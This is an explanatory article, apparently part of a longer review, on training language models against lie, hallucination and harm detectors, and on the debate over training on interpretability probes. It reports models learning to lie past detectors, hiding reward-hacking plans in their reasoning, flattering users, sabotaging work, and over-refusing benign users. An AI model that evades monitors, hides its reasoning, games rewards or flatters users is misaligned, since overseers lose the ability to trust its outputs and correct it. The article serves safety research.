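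Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation. As the detector's recall fell from 88% to 70%, the second reward model's recognition of undetected lies rose only from 35% to 55%, but the policy's lying rate jumped from about 25% to 90%. Such a jump may not be so surprising, because GRPO reinforces whichever response scores higher in its group, so a small change in the scores can reverse the direction of training.

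Exploration also made a large difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model or newly generated responses. The model trains on one prewritten lie per question and gets no feedback on its own lies, so it has little chance to learn which lies the detector misses. At realistic levels of recall, DPO kept the rate of lying below 25%. That is much lower than in the worst GRPO runs, but a rate near 25% is no improvement on the original model's 22%.

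The third factor was the KL penalty. At a recall of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but when the penalty's coefficient β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. At β = 0.001, every response followed the same template, beginning "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". At 90% recall, β mattered much less. A KL penalty can only preserve honesty that the reference model already has, and the reference model here seldom lied.

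The detector was still somewhat useful against the dishonest models. In the run with 57% recall, many of the lies scored below the threshold but well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also flagged more honest responses.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested whether larger reward models make evasion more likely, since they might learn about rare lies from fewer examples. The study used Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger reward models learned a stronger preference for undetected lies when the detector's recall was 80% or lower, but the policies trained with larger models lied less. At 99% recall, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for the smallest model to 14% for the largest.

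They attribute this partly to the larger models' greater honesty before reinforcement learning. The KL penalty adjusted automatically to keep every policy about the same distance from its reference model. In most of their comparisons, the reference model's rate of undetected lying predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preferences did. The favorable trend may therefore not hold for a large model that starts out dishonest, or for longer training with a weaker KL penalty.

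For the 14% figure, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as undetected if the probe gave it less than a 99.9% probability of being deceptive. They used this cutoff for every run, whatever its training threshold, so that they could compare runs. Some of these lies would probably have triggered the detector at its training threshold.

False positives rose sharply when the probe's training data came from a different source. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each probe to catch 90% of lies and measured how many honest answers it flagged. A probe trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest answers for a Llama model and 1.9% for a Qwen model. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. A probe trained on text by other models also did badly on a model's own writing, flagging more than half of the honest answers in some runs.

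In the basic design, a false positive sends an honest answer to the expert, who approves it, so the error only takes up the expert's time. A version without the expert gives every flagged answer −1. In Cundy and Gleave's early tests of this version, lying became more common again when recall rose above 90%, possibly because penalties on honest answers gave the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such increase, even with a false positive rate near 50%. Neither experiment measured whether the answers were still useful. Every lie in DolusChat contradicts facts in the conversation, so the results may not apply to lies about things that only the model knows.

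### Rewarding a model for correcting false claims

In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), probes directly supply the reward for training Gemma-3-12B to correct its own hallucinations, or made-up claims. The model wrote long factual answers containing about 64 checkable claims each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, provided labels for the probes by extracting and checking about 5 million claims. It found 23% of them unsupported.

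The system uses four probes. The first marks where each claim begins and ends, and the second estimates the probability that the claim is false. If that probability is at least 0.7, the policy receives the claim again in a separate prompt and can maintain, correct or retract it. The third probe scores corrections and the fourth scores retractions, each by estimating the probability that the response properly deals with the false claim.

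During training, the policy writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. A valid correction receives the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95, while a vague response receives 0 and an unreadable one receives −0.2. The reward is dense because each flagged claim gets its own graded feedback, rather than one verdict covering the whole answer. Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so they receive at most about 0.62. An extra penalty grows whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the responses, similar to how an adjustable penalty weight enforces a limit on harm.

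After training, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The total has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the policy, which made fewer false claims in its first draft, although the reward never scored those drafts.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves, after subtracting the errors they introduced.

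The complete system also wrote 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose one. Without reinforcement learning, the original model with the same detection probes and inserted corrections already had about 31% fewer hallucinations. Training roughly doubled that reduction. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini grade every response.

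The probes seem to have stayed accurate on the trained policy. The two detection probes caught about 62% of false claims before training. After training, they caught 61% when the system left the answers unchanged and 56% when it inserted corrections. Training never rewarded the policy for avoiding the detection probes, so the scoring probes are the harder test. The share of caught falsehoods that a single response properly corrected or retracted, as graded by Gemini, rose from about 17% to 52%. This share should have stayed low if the policy had mainly learned to fool the scoring probes.

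False alarms did clearer harm. The reward gives no points for standing by a true claim. Before training, the policy stood by 29–43% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, and after training it stood by almost none. The average answer contains about one such claim, which the policy now "corrects" or retracts. The 58% figure counts these as errors. In about 3% of answers, a wrong correction near the beginning disrupted the rest of the answer. In one, the model took back its claim to know of a real court case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

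### Separate scores for harm and helpfulness

*Safe RLHF*, published in 2023 by researchers at Peking University, is an early example of training a language model with a separately learned harm score. Annotators compared pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labeled each response safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the safety judgments, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for safe ones. They then trained the policy to maximize helpfulness while keeping the average cost under a limit, using an automatically adjusted penalty weight. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses in their test had fallen from 53% to 2.5%.

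The limit applied to the average harm score, so very safe responses could make up for a harmful one. For example, four responses with a score of −1 and one with a score of +4 average zero. The method also needed new human labels in each round.

Later work has often replaced the specially trained cost model with an existing safety classifier. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, used one to train a separate monitor and left the assistant's weights unchanged. They were concerned with users who spread a harmful project over several harmless-looking requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help 10% of the time when each harmful goal came in a single request, and 86% of the time when a simulated user worked toward the same goals step by step.

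Their monitor, TrajSafe, is a 3-billion-parameter model that reads each new message before the assistant answers. It can do nothing, or it can send the assistant an instruction, such as to ask about the user's purpose, leave out certain details or refuse. The reward for a whole conversation is

R = 0.5(1 − h) + 0.5s

where h is the classifier's harm score, from 0 to 1, and s measures whether the monitor intervened a sensible number of times:

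- If the user is benign, s is 1 when the monitor never intervenes. Otherwise, s is 0.3 times the share of turns without an intervention.
- If the user is malicious, s is 0 when the monitor never intervenes and 1 when it intervenes once or twice. Each further intervention subtracts 0.3, down to a minimum of 0.

In a benign five-turn conversation with a harm score of zero, a monitor that stays silent receives 1 point, one that intervenes once receives 0.62, and one that intervenes every turn receives 0.5. Most of the penalty thus comes from the first needless intervention. With a malicious user, a third intervention carries a 0.15-point penalty, so it increases the reward only if it lowers the harm score by more than 0.3.

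Setting these incentives requires both the harm classifier and a label for whether each simulated user is malicious. The training program uses this label to choose which rule applies, but the monitor doesn't receive it. The rule for malicious users has a weakness in that it rewards an intervention even when the assistant would have refused without help. If h is zero either way, intervening once raises the reward from 0.5 to 1.

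Guo and colleagues compared TrajSafe with safety classifiers that add a warning to the assistant's instructions when they flag a message. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on 132 malicious and 146 benign scenarios.

| Safeguard | Harmful help to malicious users | Refusals of benign users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 8.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 (prompts only) | 52.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-oss-safeguard (prompts only) | 29.5% | 55.5% |
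| TrajSafe before reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 15.1% |
| TrajSafe | 9.8% | 11.6% |

False positives in a chat assistant usually lead to over-refusal, which can add up over a conversation. If a classifier has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, about 23% of harmless five-message conversations will contain at least one false alarm. GPT-oss-safeguard intervened on 23% of turns with benign users, compared with 5% for TrajSafe. The benign scenarios were designed to look risky, so refusals should be less common in ordinary use.

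Training the assistant itself can weaken its other abilities. Guo and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B whose weights had been trained for safety with reinforcement learning by its developers. It scored 63.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.1% for the original model and 71.9% for the original with TrajSafe. On a test of following instructions over several turns, the scores were 35.9%, 46.5% and 45.4%, in the same order. But the comparison doesn't include a harm score for the SafeRL model, so we can't tell how much safer the training made it. TrajSafe's monitor also made each turn about 34% slower.

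### Frozen detectors and independent checks

These designs differ in whether the detector changes during training, how they protect usefulness and who judges the final model.

| Design | Detector during training | Protection for usefulness | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | Frozen, and used only for labeling | KL penalty | GPT-4o |
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen, and reads a frozen copy of the model | Checks for readable, specific text and a KL penalty | Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also labeled the probes' data |
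| Guo and colleagues | Frozen classifier | Reward for staying silent with benign users | WildGuard, a different classifier |
| Safe RLHF | Retrained between rounds | Separate helpfulness reward | Human annotators and GPT-4 |

Freezing a probe's weights doesn't prevent the representation drift that Wong and colleagues observed, because training still changes the activations. Prasad and colleagues avoided this drift by passing the policy's text through an unchanged copy of the original model and applying the scoring probes there. The policy can then change its score only by changing what it writes. Evasion is still possible, since Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations and their GRPO models learned wording that it missed.

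The extra frozen copy takes up memory, but the system may not need it after training. When Prasad and colleagues used the scoring probes to choose among 32 responses, about 55% of caught falsehoods ended in a proper correction or retraction, whether the probes read the trained policy or the frozen copy. The two sources of activations therefore led to equally good choices, but the test would give the same result if the probes overrated the same bad responses in both.

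A separate judge can reveal such mistakes only if it doesn't share them. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand, but Gemini both supplied the probes' labels and graded the final answers, so a false claim that Gemini wrongly accepts could pass both checks. Guo and colleagues trained with one classifier, HarmAug-Guard, and evaluated with another, which is better, though two safety classifiers can still make some of the same mistakes. In the lie detector experiments, GPT-4o judged honesty from the text and the background facts, without using the probe. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time in the original study and 86% in the follow-up, so the true rate of lying in the most honest models could differ noticeably from the reported one.

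## Company training runs and the dispute over training on detectors

AI companies train much larger models than the ones in these experiments, and some have publicly described learned rewards that went wrong. Several of these accounts concern a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. But Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that penalizing a model for planning to cheat can teach it to hide the plan and keep cheating.

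### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Google had a similar result by accident. In one of its training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

- features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common;
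- words related to hacking became 61% less common;
- the share of hacks that the model carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% refers to words, not to the number of hacks the model openly discussed. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as their typical features, 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Silent hacks then rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked hacking by searching for those words would have seen a large drop even though hacking increased.

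Google also had a comparable run from after it had hidden the reasoning. Hack-related language stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. It is weaker evidence about what caused the rise in hacking, because models often learn to hack without any pressure on their reasoning.

The quoted passage doesn't identify what produced the penalty. Hiding the reasoning solved the problem, which is consistent with a judge that read the whole transcript, but the penalty could also have come from a trained classifier or a fixed rule. The incident therefore shows what can happen when a penalty depends on visible reasoning, but it may not show what happens with a learned detector. The run was also small and not part of any production model.

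### The same mistake in released models

Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought in models that it released. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) collects the company's disclosures. For Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and, according to a commenter, Opus 4.7. An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes near the end of training.

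Commenters disagreed about whether the exposure mattered. One pointed out that the 8% came from computer use, office tasks and some science problems, where the reward should depend only on whether the model completed the task. Another replied that a reward model may well penalize a stated plan to cheat even if its main job is to check the result. A later model, Opus 4.8, had far less exposure than Opus 4.7, but according to another comment this made no significant difference to how stealthy it was in SHADE-Arena, which tests whether agents can carry out harmful side tasks unnoticed.

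The larger error should have been easy to find. The post suggests auditing 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of all inputs contain reasoning that should not be there, the audit has about a 0.02% chance of missing the problem. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same audit would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. For errors this rare, the post proposes an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes.

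OpenAI found that it had also graded reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that the graders were language models that read transcripts, and that their scores fed into the reward. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis that exposing the reasoning to the graders had not made it less useful for monitoring. This is less alarming than Google's result, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* also describes earlier findings as inconsistent. One likely reason is that exposure does harm only to the extent that the score depends on the content of the reasoning.

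Language-model graders already contribute to the rewards of released models, though these accounts don't show that any of these graders was a dedicated harm detector. Rewards based on probes seem to be much rarer. In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, Nanda (2026) would be "very surprised" to see frontier companies train on model internals in the near future, because doing so would complicate highly optimized training systems.

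### Flattery and goblins

Two other OpenAI accounts describe learned or indirect rewards that changed the company's products. A harm predictor could fail in similar ways, though neither reward was one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

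A small change in weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, while user ratings score it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer's reward is higher by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer's reward is higher by 0.2, although neither signal has become less accurate. A harm detector can lose its effect in the same way when designers add another reward and leave the penalty weight unchanged.

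A thumbs-down is a rough harm label, since it usually means that something went wrong. But people seldom give one to an answer that flatters them, so the ratings rewarded flattery instead of penalizing it. OpenAI's usual tests did not detect the problem either. Offline evaluations looked good, and a small group of users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw it within days. By then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

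The second account, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), examines why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. It traces much of the increase to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those containing "goblin", making the word nearly 80 times as common there as elsewhere. OpenAI also compared pairs of outputs for the same task, one with a creature word and one without. The reward for the Nerdy style favored the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

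OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The company also found many creature words in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and some of those examples came from earlier models' outputs. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did.

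Removing a faulty reward may therefore not remove the habits it produced, if developers have already copied the outputs into the next model's training data. If a harm detector slightly favored evasive wording, that habit could spread the same way and would be harder to notice than an odd word like "goblin".

### Reading the companies' accounts

The Anthropic and OpenAI accounts are good evidence that these failures get past the checks on widely used models, but much weaker evidence of what causes them. OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update and calls its explanation an early assessment. Its comparison of responses with and without the Nerdy instructions shows that the habit spread, but both sets of responses came from models trained with the reward. A proper control would be a second run that differed only in the reward, which few companies would pay for at this scale.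 Google's comparison run comes closest to such a control, but the training run was small.

We also can't estimate how often detectors fail in training from the few incidents that companies noticed, investigated and chose to publish. Failures that users can see or that make a good story are probably overrepresented. Successful uses of detectors may be missing too, because companies have commercial reasons to keep effective training methods secret. Outside review like Redwood Research's helps improve the analysis of an incident, but it doesn't cover incidents that a company never reports.

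### The case for keeping detectors out of training

Some safety researchers call training on interpretability tools, such as probes, "the most forbidden technique". The dispute intensified in early 2026 over Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models and had written about using those internals in training. Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, gives the basic objection that optimization pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

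The objection is strongest when developers need the detector to decide whether a model is safe. Suppose 20% of candidate models are deceptive, and a detector flags 90% of the deceptive ones and 5% of the honest ones. A model that passes has about a 2.6% chance of being deceptive. If training against the detector lowers its recall to 30% and changes nothing else, the chance rises to about 16%. A pass looks the same in both cases, and the developer may not know that the recall has fallen.

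One commenter on Nanda's post argues that developers need something "further upstream" to check. If they train on a model's behavior, they can still read its reasoning. If they train on the reasoning too, they can still examine the activations. If they also train on the activations and the bad behavior disappears, it may only be hidden. The commenter expects companies to adopt any useful training method unless someone has already shown that it hides misconduct, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

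Developers can act on what a detector finds without including the detector in the reward. They can stop a run, close a loophole or replace a bad task. Wong and colleagues also stress that monitoring can't replace careful design of the training tasks.

### The case for training on some of them

However, if developers leave the detector out of training, training still reinforces hacks that nothing penalizes, as it did in every unmonitored run of Wong and colleagues' standard coding task. Developers would then be able to trust the detector but would have a model that cheats.

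Learning to cheat may also make models misbehave in other ways. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarizes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack real coding tasks also became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Anthropic had first trained the models on synthetic documents. Three remedies worked, including preventing the hacking. When the UK's AI Security Institute reproduced the experiment with open models, the models hacked consistently but became misaligned much less consistently.

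In the deception example, training might reduce the share of deceptive models from 20% to 2% while cutting the detector's recall to 30%. A model that passes would then have about a 1.5% chance of being deceptive, down from the original 2.6%, so the model can be safer even though the detector is worse. But developers couldn't tell from the damaged detector whether deception had fallen to 2% or stayed at 20%. Both outcomes are plausible, since Cundy and Gleave's strong detectors produced mostly honest models and their weak ones produced models that lied without being caught.

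Nanda argues that researchers should find out what happens when companies train on model internals, but doesn't argue that companies should start now. All training optimizes a proxy, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on behavior but forbid those based on internals. Internals might also help with goals that are hard to judge from text, such as whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew it was being tested. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, likewise value probes because they can reward the process behind an output as well as the output, though both researchers share the worry about reliability.

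Nanda also questions how much a ban would protect. Companies have only recently begun to report interpretability results in their system cards, and Nanda does not yet trust any lie detector. This weakens the case for a ban, but it should also make developers reluctant to train on these detectors, because an unreliable detector has more errors for the model to exploit.

How robust a detector must be also depends on how hard it is for the model to behave well, because training tends to find the easiest way to a high reward. The detector has to be extremely robust if fooling it is the only way to do well, but if honest work can earn nearly as much, it only has to make cheating the less attractive option. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems reduced hacking.

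People disagree about whether it helps that policy-gradient training uses only the detector's score. A developer could instead send gradients through the probe, which would show exactly which changes in the activations lower the score. Nanda finds the score-only method less worrying. A commenter suspects the opposite, arguing that gradients would mostly teach the model to fool one probe, while training on the score alone might teach it to think in ways that many probes miss. Wong and colleagues have since shown that an ordinary penalty is enough to make a model shift its activations away from a probe, but they didn't compare the two methods.

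### Holding one detector back

A compromise is to train on one detector and keep another for evaluation. This fits Nanda's reply to the upstream argument, which is that interpretability includes many tools, and breaking a simple linear probe does not necessarily break a nonlinear probe or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

The second detector, which is held back from training, needs to catch misconduct that the first one misses. Another judge may not do this, because in Wong and colleagues' experiments, evasion learned against one judge also worked against three others. A detector that uses different information, such as a probe when the reward comes from a judge, seems a better choice. Even then, developers should test it on known examples of misconduct from the trained model.

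Retraining helps a detector keep up with a changing policy, but Nanda worries more about probes that developers retrain regularly, say every 100 steps, than about frozen ones. Each new probe finds whatever trace of the misconduct remains, and training then pushes the model to remove that trace too. Developers can probably still train a new probe that works after training against a frozen one, but after many rounds of retraining there may be nothing left for a new probe to find. One commenter objected that if a model has shifted its activations once in a way that a new probe can still detect, it may do the same again. An experiment could settle this by comparing how well new probes work after each kind of training.

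Developers also have to avoid using the second, held-back detector to decide what to train next. Retraining until a model passes selects for dishonest models that the detector misses, even if the detector is never part of the reward. Suppose only 10% of training runs produce an honest model, and the detector misses 10% of dishonest models and never flags an honest one. A developer who trains once and cancels the release if the model fails will release a dishonest model 9% of the time. If the developer instead retrains until a model passes, the released model will be dishonest 47% of the time.
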